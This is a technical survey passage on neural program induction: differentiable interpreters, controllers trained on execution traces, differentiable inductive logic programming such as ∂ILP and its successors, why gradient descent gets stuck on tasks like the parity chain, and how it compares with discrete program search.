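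Without hints, however, training never produced a perfect network, even for breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of distance from a starting point. The best networks tended to use their states to label distances, so a network with k states worked mostly on the first k layers of the graph and failed further out.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the discrete design to insertion sort. After training on lists of 16 numbers, their network sorted every test list of 128. This required an extra training signal that marked whether the current number had reached its place. Without that signal, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16, although it was still supervised on every node's state and every movement of a number. The network had the information it needed but did not learn to use it.

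### Traces that leave out the internal state

All these methods give the learner information about the algorithm's structure, through named subprograms or labelled states. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, withhold this information. Their learner is given a machine that moves around a grid, and at each step it receives only the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves, without the machine's internal state, such as whether a carry is pending.

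The learned controller has a state vector h and three trainable matrices for each symbol x:

new state = A[x] h  symbol to write = largest entry of B[x] h  move = largest entry of C[x] h

If h and the columns of the matrices are one-hot, this is an ordinary table of states and transitions. Training can start from general values because the matrices vary smoothly, and the grid itself stays discrete. The best controllers were correct at every step up to the longest lengths tested:

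| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Longest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines takes about 50 million steps. Another controller learned to run programs written on the grid as descriptions of Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers. After training on 75 traces of five programs with inputs of at most five symbols, it correctly ran those programs and five new ones on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

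Papazov and colleagues extracted discrete controllers from the trained ones and proved them correct for all valid inputs. The proofs for the original soft controllers also assume that their internal states don't drift too far over long runs. Success depended on the training schedule. A version whose matrices contain probabilities is easier to discretise, but it could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

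### How much was left to learn

In the sorting sketches, the COMPARE slot replaces only one line of the Forth program that Bošnjak and colleagues had written. With ten digits there are only 100 possible pairs to compare, so 256 training sequences probably covered most of the comparisons the slot had to make. For addition, the slots had to learn a table of 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. The perfect accuracy on long inputs is mostly due to the hand-written loops.

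With complete traces, even less of the algorithm is missing. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach two-layer networks to carry out binary arithmetic exactly, with high probability. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, averages the outputs of many of them and rounds after every step. A person must also break the algorithm into small rules and encode them so that they don't interfere with one another. Forty such rules are enough to add two 10-bit numbers. The training data thus contain the entire algorithm, and the networks learn to store and apply it. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same theory to graph algorithms.

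Bošnjak and colleagues argued that training data are scarce for most tasks, and that people often know the outline of a procedure but not every detail. A sketch lets people supply only the outline, whereas a Neural Programmer-Interpreter needs complete execution traces. The word problems support this argument better than sorting does, because it is hard to write a rule that turns any English question into the right operations.

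Reed and de Freitas likewise argued for a few detailed examples instead of many simple ones. In one of their tasks, the network used images of a 3D car to move the camera to a target view. It succeeded on about 90% of cars it hadn't seen in training. The procedure was simple, but the network had to learn to recognise the car's position from pixels. They acknowledged that combining a separate image classifier with a conventional route-finding program would also have been sensible.

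Traces are also easy to obtain when programs already exist, because running a program produces them. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that *Code World Model*, a language model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on traces from over 120 million Python functions. The model receives the code along with the trace, so it learns to predict what a given program will do, which is closer to learning an interpreter than to finding an unknown program.

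The controllers of Papazov and colleagues are the strongest evidence that step-by-step supervision can leave something substantial to learn. A person had to design the machine that produced the traces, but the controllers had to learn what to remember between steps. The traces were also consistent with incorrect controllers. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the correct 11-state one on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Many of their trained models were large enough to represent this faulty controller, yet most of them learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits. Why gradient descent favoured the correct behaviour is still unknown.

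## Logical rules learned by gradient descent

Sketches and execution traces fix much of the order in which a program works, but a logic program is a set of if-then rules with no fixed order. A general reasoning procedure applies whichever rules fit until no new conclusions follow. Inductive logic programming, a field dating from 1991, infers such rules from examples. Its classical systems search among discrete rules. In 2017 two researchers at DeepMind trained the choice of rules by gradient descent instead, and other groups have continued this work into 2026.

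### A family tree and a rule to find

A standard example, found in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), starts from eight facts about a family. Names replace the original letters here. Ida is the mother of Alan, and Alan is the father of Ben and Clara. Ben is the father of Dora and Eric, Clara is the mother of Fay and Gus, and Fay is the mother of Hal.

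The positive examples are the seven grandparent pairs, such as Ida and Ben. The negative examples are pairs for which the relation is false, such as Alan and Ben. A solution is a set of rules that, together with the facts, implies every positive example and no negative one:

```
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
parent(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)
parent(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)
```

Here "father" is a predicate, the name of a relation or property, and father(X, Y) is an atom. The atom to the left of the arrow is the head of the rule, and the atoms to the right are its body. The head is true if there are people who make every atom in the body true. The rules contain only variables, so they work for any family.

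The predicate "parent" does not appear in the data, so the learner has to invent it. Doing so shortens the program from four rules and 12 atoms to three rules and seven atoms, as *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) points out.

Classical systems either start from particular examples and generalise, or start from a rule that covers everything and narrow it until it implies no negative examples. Most require the program to fit every example. If someone records by mistake that Ida is not Ben's grandparent, the correct program implies a negative example, so the system has to reject that program. It then finds nothing, or finds more complicated rules that happen to fit the mistake.

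Some symbolic systems tolerate errors in their data. nFOIL (2005) learned rules from noisy data by combining them with a statistical classifier, but it could not learn recursive rules, whose bodies use the predicate in the head. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) selects rules by minimizing their length plus the length of a description of the data given those rules. A wrong label therefore increases the total for a program that contradicts it, but does not rule the program out.

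### Weights over pairs of rules

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduced differentiable inductive logic programming, or ∂ILP. A person first writes a template for the program that lists the predicates to invent, the number of arguments each one takes and the number of inference steps to run. For each rule, the template also gives the number of extra variables, like Z above, in the body and whether the body may use learned predicates.

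Software then generates every rule that fits the template, except duplicates, rules whose head also appears in the body, and rules with a head variable missing from the body. All rules have exactly two atoms in the body, and at most two rules define each learned predicate. With one given relation p and one target relation q, a template without extra variables produces eight candidate rules. A template with one extra variable and at least one use of q in the body produces 58.

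Each pair of rules has a trainable score, for a total of 8 × 58 = 464 in this small problem, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Evans and Grefenstette had first given each rule its own weight, which takes much less memory. That version got stuck on harder tasks because the conclusions of two rules for the same predicate could overwrite each other.

During inference, the system stores a number between 0 and 1 for every possible fact, which represents the probability that the fact is true. The given facts start at 1 and all others at 0. For a rule with an extra variable Z, one step computes

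value of head = largest, over all Z, of (first atom × second atom)

So multiplication stands for "and", and the maximum stands for "there is some Z". When two rules define a predicate, the system takes the larger of their results. It averages these results over all pairs of rules, using the trained weights, to get a value b. If the fact already had the value a, its new value is

a + b − ab

This is a soft "or". After the last step, an example with value v has a loss of −log v if it is positive and −log(1 − v) if it is negative.

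Evans and Grefenstette chose these operations because of their slopes. Taking the smaller of two values would also represent "and", but the slope would then be zero for the larger value. Another common choice, max(0, x + y − 1), has zero slope when x + y is below 1. Multiplication did at least as well as both alternatives on 19 of 20 tasks.

### One inference step

Suppose a damaged register gives a probability of 0.9 that Ida is Alan's parent, and 0.8 each that Alan is the parent of Ben and of Clara. To keep the example small, let a single rule define "grandparent", with two candidates:

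```
A (weight 0.6):  grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
B (weight 0.4):  grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(Z, X), parent(Z, Y)
```

Rule B describes people who share a parent. One step gives:

| Pair | Correct label | Rule A | Rule B | Blend | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, Ben | true | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Ben, Clara | false | 0 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.26 | 0.30 |

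Both examples push weight from B to A. If A's weight rises to 0.9, the losses fall to 0.43 and 0.07.

Recursive rules need several steps because each step can build on earlier conclusions. But the soft "or" also counts the same evidence again at each step. With the original weights, a second step raises the value for Ida and Ben from 0.43 to 0.68 and the value for Ben and Clara from 0.26 to 0.45, although there is no new evidence. This repeated counting no longer matters once all facts and weights are 0 or 1.

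### Success rates on twenty tasks

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about numbers, lists, family trees and graphs. They trained it 200 times on each task from different random weights. A run succeeded if its mean squared error on new facts was below 0.0001.

| Task | Learned predicates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven tasks, including "less than" and finding cycles in a graph | 1 or 2 | 100% |
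| Grandparent | 2 | 96.5% |
| Node with at least two children | 2 | 95% |
| Node with a neighbour of the same colour | 2 | 94.5% |
| Length of a list | 2 | 92.5% |
| Uncle | 2 | 70% |
| Node next to a red node | 2 | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, by inventing "add 2" | 2 | 48.5% |
| Multiples of 5 | 2 | 14% |
| Multiples of 3 | 3 | 10% |

The template had a large effect. One of the eleven tasks that the system solved on every run was also to recognise even numbers, but its template specified an invented predicate that took one number instead of two. The system then invented "odd".

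For multiples of 3, the training data covered only the numbers 0 to 6. One successful run learned these rules, in which succ(X, Y) means that Y is X + 1:

```
target(X) ← zero(X)
target(X) ← target(Y), pred1(Y, X)
pred1(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), pred2(Z, Y)
pred2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

The system invented pred2, which means "add 2", and used it to build pred1, which means "add 3". The rules are correct for numbers of any size. Evans and Grefenstette supplied "add 2" and "add 3" from this task as given facts for learning multiples of 5, which made that task easier than it looks.

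To extract the rules, they applied the softmax to the trained scores and printed every rule with a probability above 0.1. On correctly labelled data, runs that didn't get stuck put all their weight on one choice for each predicate, so discretisation didn't reduce accuracy. Kurach and colleagues' random-access machines often failed when discretised. ∂ILP probably does better because each rule applies to every person or number at once, so a blend of different rules is likely to give a wrong value somewhere.

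Low success rates are also less of a problem here than in other systems. The rules can't refer to particular numbers or people, so a run that fits the training data usually generalises. It is therefore possible to train many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. Even at a success rate of 10%, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty runs is correct.

On these clean tasks, though, gradient descent had only a small advantage over search. Metagol, a leading symbolic system, solved 17 of the 20 within the same 24-hour limit and went into an infinite loop on the other three.

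### Wrong labels and handwritten digits

To test tolerance of errors, Evans and Grefenstette moved a share of the positive examples to the negative set and the same share of the negative examples to the positive set. The labels stayed wrong throughout training. They measured mean squared error, for which answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25:

| Task | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
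|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.425 | 0.686 |
| Less than | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.486 |
| List member | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Son | 0 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 | 0.483 |
| Connected nodes | 0 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.483 |
| Undirected edge | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.302 |

A few wrong labels add to the loss, but no short general rule can fit them, so the correct rule still has the lowest loss. How many wrong labels can be tolerated depends on the task. The predecessor relation holds for only 9 of the 100 pairs of numbers from 0 to 9. With 20% of labels wrong, about 18 false pairs are labelled positive, compared with only about seven true ones. This probably explains why wrong labels hurt performance more on this task than on "less than", which holds for 45 pairs.

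The digit experiments connected ∂ILP to an image network already trained to recognise handwritten digits. For a picture of a 2, the network might give a probability of 0.8 to 2 and 0.1 each to 4 and 5, and ∂ILP used these as the starting values of its facts. In one task, ∂ILP received two pictures and had to learn from true-or-false labels to tell whether the left number was smaller. Evans and Grefenstette removed some pairs of numbers from the training data, so it might never be trained on a 2 next to a 4. An ordinary network got steadily worse as they removed more pairs, while ∂ILP still did well with 70% of them removed.

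Some of the learned rules were easy to read, but others were harder. One correct solution to the same task lists consecutive numbers upwards from the left number and checks whether the right number is among them.

In these tests the image network had been trained on labelled digits and was kept fixed. In further tests, Evans and Grefenstette trained the last step of digit recognition together with the rules. When the task was to recognise whether one number is the predecessor of another, the system learned to map each digit n to 9 − n and then used the successor relation. The combined system gave the right answers, but anyone who read only the rule would think it had learned the opposite relation.

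### Why it stayed small

The memory needed by ∂ILP grows very quickly. Its largest intermediate results take up

3 × possible facts × constants × pairs of candidate rules

numbers, where the constants are the people or other objects in the data. A relation between two people has a possible fact for every pair, so the total grows with the cube of the number of people. For the problem above with 464 pairs of rules, four people require about 184,000 numbers. A hundred people require 2.8 billion, or about 11 gigabytes in single precision. Predicates with three arguments would need a hundred times more again, so Evans and Grefenstette allowed at most two. That excluded some problems Metagol could solve, such as one about chess strategy.

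The system allows at most two atoms in a rule's body and two rules per predicate, but it can still express longer programs by inventing more predicates to split up long rules. However, each invented predicate needs its own table of rule pairs, and the task with three learned predicates had the lowest success rate.

Evans and Grefenstette considered templates the key weakness of their system and of others in the field. A person who knows roughly what the solution looks like can choose a template that makes the solution much easier to find. The system's templates still left more open than Metagol's, which specify where each variable goes. Evans and Grefenstette also tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, but this required a large cluster of computers.

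### Successors up to 2026

Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, extended ∂ILP to invent predicates on a large scale. They argued that gradient descent can make use of the dimensions that extra predicates add, even though extra predicates usually make symbolic search harder by adding combinations to try. Their system learned programs that earlier neural-symbolic systems could not, and people no longer had to specify the solution's precise structure. In the original ∂ILP design, however, every added predicate increases the memory required.

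DFORL, a 2024 system by Kun Gao, Katsumi Inoue and colleagues, works without templates and without holding every possible fact in memory. It first converts the facts into a table in which each row assigns particular people to the variables. Each column except the last is an atom that might go in the rule's body, such as father(X, Z), and the last column records whether the head is true. The network then learns which columns to combine.

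*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks in this line of work represent "and". The weights on the atoms sum to 1. The network subtracts a threshold d from the weighted sum, replaces negative results with 0 and divides by 1 − d. With two atoms at weight 0.5 and d = 0.5, the result is 1 if both are true and 0 if only one is.

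This conversion produces a very large table. When Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) used it in *ANDRE* on data about the locations of countries, 1,110 facts became 1.8 million training rows. A table also can't have a column for a predicate nobody has recorded, such as "parent" in the family example, so ANDRE learned "grandparent" as four rules, one for each combination of mother and father.

ANDRE gives every candidate atom in a rule three options, which are to include it, include its negation or leave it out. Rules can therefore have more than two atoms in the body. It also replaces multiplication, because a product of many uncertain values shrinks even when all of them are high. Ten atoms at 0.9 multiply to 0.35. ANDRE instead takes a weighted average of the atoms' values B₁, B₂ and so on, with most of the weight on the smallest:

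and(B) = Σⱼ Bⱼ exp(−βBⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−βBₖ)

With ten values of 0.9, this gives 0.9. Sharifi and colleagues set β to 20, which brings the result close to the minimum but still leaves a slope. In tests with uncertain inputs, average accuracy was 92% with these operations and 76% with products.

ANDRE and DFORL both reportedly achieved perfect accuracy on ten classical tasks. But a person had to list the candidate atoms for each task, and for "predecessor" the list contained only the correct atom. Recursion was also easier than in ∂ILP, because the table for even numbers already included whether smaller numbers were even. The comparison lists ∂ILP as failing on even numbers, but Evans and Grefenstette had reported success in every run with one template and in about half the runs with another.

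The printed rules make it possible to check such results. One of ANDRE's rules for "son" is

```
son(X1, X3) ← father(X3, X1)
```

This makes every daughter a son as well. It may be a printing error, since the atom isn't in the published list of candidates for the task.

ANDRE can handle much larger datasets than ∂ILP. One such dataset has 49 relations among 135 biomedical concepts, which makes nearly 900,000 possible facts. ANDRE's mean reciprocal rank on it was 0.772, compared with 0.750 for DFORL, where 1 would mean that the correct answer always came first. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a sensible rule. One rule extracted from the countries data implies that a place lies inside another if both border the same third place. It was 99.3% accurate, presumably because the relation is false for almost every pair and the rule seldom applies.

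Sharifi and colleagues also tested ANDRE in 14 settings with up to 25% of labels wrong. It recovered the correct rules in nine, while DFORL did so in one. Those rules combined simple yes-or-no properties and had no variables, and the comparison did not include ∂ILP. The results therefore don't establish whether ANDRE tolerates wrong labels better than ∂ILP when learning relations such as "less than".

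Gao and colleagues addressed the need for labelled images with γILP, which groups similar pictures into clusters and learns rules about the clusters, so nobody has to label which picture is a 2. Unlike DFORL, it also makes the assignment of objects to variables differentiable. When the data include no relations, γILP puts placeholders in the rules, and a language model describes them in words from the pictures they apply to. The researchers report strong results on relational data, both symbolic and in images, and on Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of simple shapes arranged according to a hidden rule. γILP still restricts the form of the rules. For example, if a rule defines a relation between two objects and uses one extra variable, its body has to form a chain from one object to the other.

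Researchers are therefore still trying to train readable programs by gradient descent. Other recent examples include *GLIDR* (2025) and *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026). But DFORL and ANDRE scaled up partly by simplifying the problem. During training, ∂ILP ran a soft version of the whole program for several steps and had to invent the predicates that connected them. ANDRE selects columns from a table of known truth values and takes a single step, which is closer to ordinary classification than to learning a procedure.

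## Why gradient descent gets stuck, and how discrete search compared

On their hardest tasks, ∂ILP and the Neural Random-Access Machine reached a correct solution from only about one random starting point in ten. To find out why the other runs fail, Gaunt and colleagues built a problem small enough to analyse by hand. They then tested gradient descent and three conventional search methods on the same twelve programming tasks.

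### The parity chain

The parity chain is a ring of K unknown bits. The first bit is 0, and every two neighbours must have an even sum, so they must be equal. The only solution is all zeros, which a person can find by copying the first bit around the ring.

The soft version stores a probability μᵢ that bit i is 1. It treats the bits as independent, so the probability that bits i and i+1 agree is

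aᵢ = μᵢ μᵢ₊₁ + (1 − μᵢ)(1 − μᵢ₊₁)

and the loss is the sum of −ln aᵢ over all neighbouring pairs.

Suppose a ring of five has reached the probabilities 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5. The two 1s agree with certainty, and each of the other four pairs agrees with probability one half. The loss is therefore 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, while the correct solution has a loss of 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the trainable score of bit i is

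−μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) × [(2μᵢ₋₁ − 1)/aᵢ₋₁ + (2μᵢ₊₁ − 1)/aᵢ]

Each bit at 0.5 has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, so the two neighbours' terms cancel and the bracket is −1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 0. For the bits at 0 or 1, the factor μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) is zero. Every slope is therefore zero, and training stops.

Training can still escape from some points where the gradient is zero. A ring of four with probabilities 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 also has zero slopes, and its loss is 2.77. Changing it slightly to 0, 0.45, 0.9, 0.45 lowers the loss to 2.75, so a small disturbance can restart training. In the ring of five, the matching change to 0, 0.45, 0.9, 0.9, 0.45 raises the loss to 2.95, because the two positions that were 1 no longer always agree. Every other small change raises it too. A block of two or more 1s is therefore a local optimum, which traps training. A single 1 between two 0.5s is a saddle point, where some small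 changes lower the loss.

Gaunt and colleagues proved that the slopes vanish and counted at least 2^((K−1)/2) such states. These can be constructed by setting every second bit to either 0 or 1, then filling each gap with the value of its two neighbours if they agree, or with 0.5 if they differ. Each extra pair of bits roughly doubles the number of possibilities. For K = 5 the formula gives four states, which are the correct solution, two rings with a single 1, and the trap above. For K = 128 it gives more than 10¹⁹. Some of these are saddle points, but the number of real traps also grows exponentially, because each long enough stretch of the ring may or may not contain a block of 1s.

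Training might still avoid the traps if few starting points led to them. Gaunt and colleagues tested this with 100 random initialisations at each length. They also tried 100 combinations of settings, running each ten times. The settings included noise and a reward for keeping the probabilities spread out early in training.

| Length of ring | Plain training | Best settings | Average over all settings |
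|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 8 | 53% | 100% | 42% |
| 16 | 14% | 100% | 21% |
| 32 | 0% | 70% | 4% |
| 64 | 0% | 80% | 1% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plain training always succeeded at length 4, where the only wrong state of this kind is a saddle point. The 80% success rate at length 64 comes from one unusual combination of settings. With those settings, the successful runs followed almost identical paths regardless of where they started. The other search methods solve these problems easily.

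### Noise and restarts

Training could escape the trap in the ring of five by shortening the block of 1s, moving from 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 to 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5. On the straight path between these states, the loss rises from 2.77 to 2.94 and then returns to 2.77. The new state has only one 1, and from there the loss can fall to zero. Gradient descent with small steps doesn't climb the rise, but random disturbances might carry it over.

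Neelakantan and colleagues added such disturbances to several models. At step t they added a random number to every slope, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

σₜ² = η / (1 + t)^0.55

where η was 0.01, 0.3 or 1. With η = 1, the standard deviation starts at 1 and falls to about 0.08 after 10,000 steps, so training explores widely at first and settles down later. Their results for three models that learn procedures were:

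| Model and task | What counted as success | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Programmer, questions about one column | every test answer correct | 1 of 216 runs | 9 of 216 runs |
| Neural Random-Access Machine, k-th item in a linked list | every answer correct | 1.3% of runs | 11.3% of runs |
| Neural GPU, binary multiplication | error below 1% | 28 of 7,290 runs | 58 of 7,290 runs |

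At these rates, a 95% chance of at least one fully correct Neural Programmer takes about 70 runs with noise and 650 without, though the 650 is only a rough estimate because it is based on one success. The second row averages the three best combinations of settings found in an earlier search. Noise raised the success rate from 0% to 22% with one combination, but only from 3% to 7% with another.

The Neural GPU, a network that repeatedly applies the same small computation across a grid of numbers, was trained on 20-digit numbers and tested on multiplying 200-digit ones. Its restarts also had a low success rate, even though it has no built-in operations, so the problem is not limited to models that blend them.

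Noise mattered much less for an ordinary network with 20 hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, as long as its initial weights were well chosen. Its best accuracy was then 97.4% without noise and 97.5% with it. When all the weights started at zero, noise raised the best accuracy from 11.4% to 94.5%. Neelakantan and colleagues argued that good initial weights are harder to find for complicated models such as the Neural Programmer, so noise can help them more.

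Later systems still depend on noise and restarts. Macfarlane and colleagues use both to avoid local minima when the Neural Language Interpreter searches for a program. The searches from different starting points are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### Twelve tasks and four search methods

For the benchmark, Gaunt and colleagues wrote four interpreters in TerpreT, which represents program text as a set of slots to fill. The first runs Turing machines, whose programs are tables of rules for reading, writing and moving along a tape. The second runs Boolean circuits, in which each step applies a logic gate to values on a few wires. The third is the Basic Block model, and the fourth is a version closer to assembly language, in which execution continues to the next line unless an instruction causes a jump.

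They compared four ways of filling the slots:

- Gradient descent replaces each choice with trainable probabilities and adjusts them to fit the examples.
- Integer linear programming describes the program and its execution with linear equations and inequalities, whose variables must in the end be 0 or 1. The Gurobi software solved these.
- An SMT solver, here Z3, receives the same problem as a list of logical conditions on whole numbers and searches for values that satisfy all of them.
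- Sketch, a system for completing partial programs, treats the interpreter as the part already written and the program text as the holes. It proposes values for the holes, checks them, and adds any case that fails to the conditions for its next attempt.

Every method received the same TerpreT description and the same 5 to 16 input-output examples. Each conventional method had a single run of up to four hours, with no task-specific tuning. Gradient descent had 20 plain runs per task, then 20 runs for each of 120 combinations of settings, or 2,400 more. The two linked-list tasks had fewer runs because they were so slow.

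The percentages below are restart success rates, and the times are seconds to a solution. A dash means that the method found none.

| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, plain | Gradient descent, best settings | Integer programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert every bit | 10⁴ | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: put a 0 in front | 10⁹ | 60% | 100% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
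| Turing machine: subtract 1 | 10⁹ | 5% | 25% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: swap two bits if a third is 1 | 10¹⁰ | – | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Circuit: add three bits (full adder) | 10¹³ | – | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: add two 2-bit numbers | 10²² | – | – | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
| Basic Block: look up an array element | 10¹⁴ | 15% | 50% | 98 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Basic Block: subtract 1 from every element | 10¹⁹ | – | 5% | – | – | 559 |
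| Basic Block: k-th item in a linked list | 10³³ | – | – | – | – | 5,493 |
| Assembly: look up an array element | 10¹³ | 20% | 90% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Assembly: subtract 1 from every element | 10²⁰ | – | – | – | – | 69 |
| Assembly: k-th item in a linked list | 10²⁹ | – | – | – | – | 17 |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and integer programming each solved eight, and gradient descent solved six. Even where gradient descent succeeded, it was usually far slower. On the Turing machine that subtracts 1, a plain gradient descent run took about 163 seconds and succeeded one time in twenty, so finding a solution took nearly an hour on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for Sketch.

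The circuits are the most surprising failure, since none needs more than eight gates. Gradient descent found no solution in 2,400 runs on any of them. Most runs had stopped at a local optimum, but some were still improving, so Gaunt and colleagues repeated the search on the two smaller circuits with five times as many training steps. One run in 2,400 then solved the conditional swap and three solved the full adder.

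Gradient descent solved one task that Z3 and integer programming did not. It found a Basic Block program that subtracts 1 from every element of an array, but in only one run of 2,400. Sketch found one in less than ten minutes. Gaunt and colleagues explain that Sketch processes a problem more thoroughly before searching, which makes it slower than Z3 on small tasks but lets it finish the larger ones.

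The choice of language also affected the solvers. The Basic Block and assembly languages can express the same programs, but Sketch took an hour and a half to find the linked-list program in one and 17 seconds in the other. Feser and colleagues found a similar effect on gradient descent when they replaced jumps with built-in loops.

Discrete search had limits too. None of the four methods found an assembly program that merges two sorted lists, even after 40 hours. The shortest known solution has 22 lines, and there are about 10¹⁰³ programs of that size. Solvers can also slow down sharply as the number of examples grows, and this benchmark never used more than 16. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (2026) used Z3 to search for the best-scoring program. Z3 was competitive when given three or four recorded examples of behaviour but scaled very poorly beyond that, and realistic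 datasets would have hundreds or thousands.

The benchmark also tested only the search for a program that fits a few exact examples, with no images to recognise or sentences to interpret. A differentiable interpreter can train together with a network that does these things, as ∂ILP did with handwritten digits, whereas a solver needs the images converted into symbols first. Gaunt and colleagues remained optimistic about this kind of joint training, and about using machine learning to guide a conventional search.

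### Spare gates and wires

Gaunt and colleagues gave every method the smallest program size that could solve each task. This limit keeps the search space small, which helps a solver, but it made the tasks harder for gradient descent.

They first tested this with NAND, a gate that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Building it from the available operations takes two gates and two wires. With that many, there are 14 independent numbers to train and only one correct solution, which training found in 36% of 100 runs. In one of the states where training stalled, an input of the first gate was split equally between the two wires, much like the halves in the parity chain. Adding a third gate and a third wire gave 30 numbers to train and several correct solutions, and the success rate rose to 60%.

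Extra trainable numbers probably help because they turn many local optima into saddle points, an explanation that comes from research on ordinary neural networks. A state is a local optimum only if no direction leads downhill, and each additional number adds a direction that might. The training curves fit this explanation, since runs with the spare gate more often paused on a plateau and then continued to improve.

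With the full adder, too, gradient descent succeeded more often as Gaunt and colleagues added gates and wires beyond the minimum of five gates and four wires. Its average time to a solution did not clearly increase, whereas Sketch took longer as the circuit grew. Gradient descent therefore has an advantage when nobody knows how large a program has to be. A user can provide too many gates and remove the unnecessary ones afterwards, as Gaunt and colleagues did with one of the learned adders.

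Redundancy may also explain why Kurach and colleagues' Neural Random-Access Machine solved tasks that the TerpreT interpreters did not, including finding the k-th item in a linked list. Gaunt and colleagues suggested, but did not test, two reasons. All of the machine's modules run at every step, so several partial solutions could develop side by side and rarely write to the same memory cells. Its neural controller can also choose a different circuit at each step, which allows more freedom than a fixed program text. Neural networks tend to learn average behaviour before they learn to react to particular inputs, so the controller may begin by repeating one circuit, which is close to a loop.

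The two results are not quite comparable, though. The linked-list machine worked in its soft form but mostly failed after discretisation, whereas Gaunt and colleagues counted a TerpreT run as successful only if it reached a discrete program. Some of the machine's apparent advantage may therefore come from solutions that they would have counted as failures.

### Fifty predicates instead of three

Purgał and colleagues tested redundancy directly in their extension of ∂ILP by letting the system define far more predicates than a solution needs. The task was to recognise multiples of 6, which requires defining at least three predicates.

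| Predicates available | Runs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.11% |
| 50 | 100 | 60% |

A single run with fifty predicates has a 60% chance of success, and matching that with five predicates would take roughly 800 separate runs. The larger system may do better partly because it contains many small systems, each with its own random start, but this can't account for the whole improvement.

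Extra predicates also made an approach work that had failed before. Evans and Grefenstette had given up on giving each rule its own weight because training got stuck. Purgał and colleagues divided the weights further, with a separate one for each atom in a rule. With 150 predicates available, their system learned multiples of 3 in 91% of runs, while their copy of the original ∂ILP, given the same general rule forms, never learned them.

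The benefit depended on the task. The system learned "add 2" in 99% of runs but "add 4" in only 4%, although "add 4" needs just one more predicate. Purgał and colleagues attribute the gap to rules that connect two variables through a third, as the grandparent rule does. Multiples of 5 takes more predicates, but most of them can describe a single number, and the system learned it in 61% of runs. The original ∂ILP did better on "less than or equal to", learning it in 100% of runs against 30% for the system. All the possible programs for that task fit in one of ∂ILP's weight tables, so training amounts to trying every one.

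More freedom can also allow more wrong programs. On the grandparent task, 92% of the trained programs were correct on the training data but only 38% were correct on new data. In Feser and colleagues' experiments, a few extra instructions did even more harm unless numbers and pointers had separate registers. Extra components seem to help most when the parts of a program can be learned without interfering with one another. An unnecessary gate does no harm if it writes to an unused wire, but an unnecessary instruction may overwrite a value that later steps need.

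### Networks made of millions of gates

Logic gate networks use much more redundancy. In 2022 Felix Petersen and colleagues trained networks made entirely of two-input gates to classify images. They gave each of the sixteen possible gates a smooth formula, such as a × b for AND, so that they could blend the gates during training (*Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, 2026).

Yousefi and colleagues put the number of possible circuits at about 10^462,382 for a network that reads handwritten digits and about 10^3,699,056 for one that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. TerpreT's gradient descent had almost always failed on a full adder, which had only 10¹³ possible circuits, so the number of candidates clearly does not determine whether training works. An image classifier adds up the outputs of thousands of gates and chooses the category with the largest total, so a few bad gates hardly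 matter and an enormous number of circuits are about equally good, whereas a single wrong gate makes an adder give wrong sums. Yousefi and colleagues' networks reached about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is useful for a circuit that takes very little computation to run but far from the exact behaviour that a program needs.

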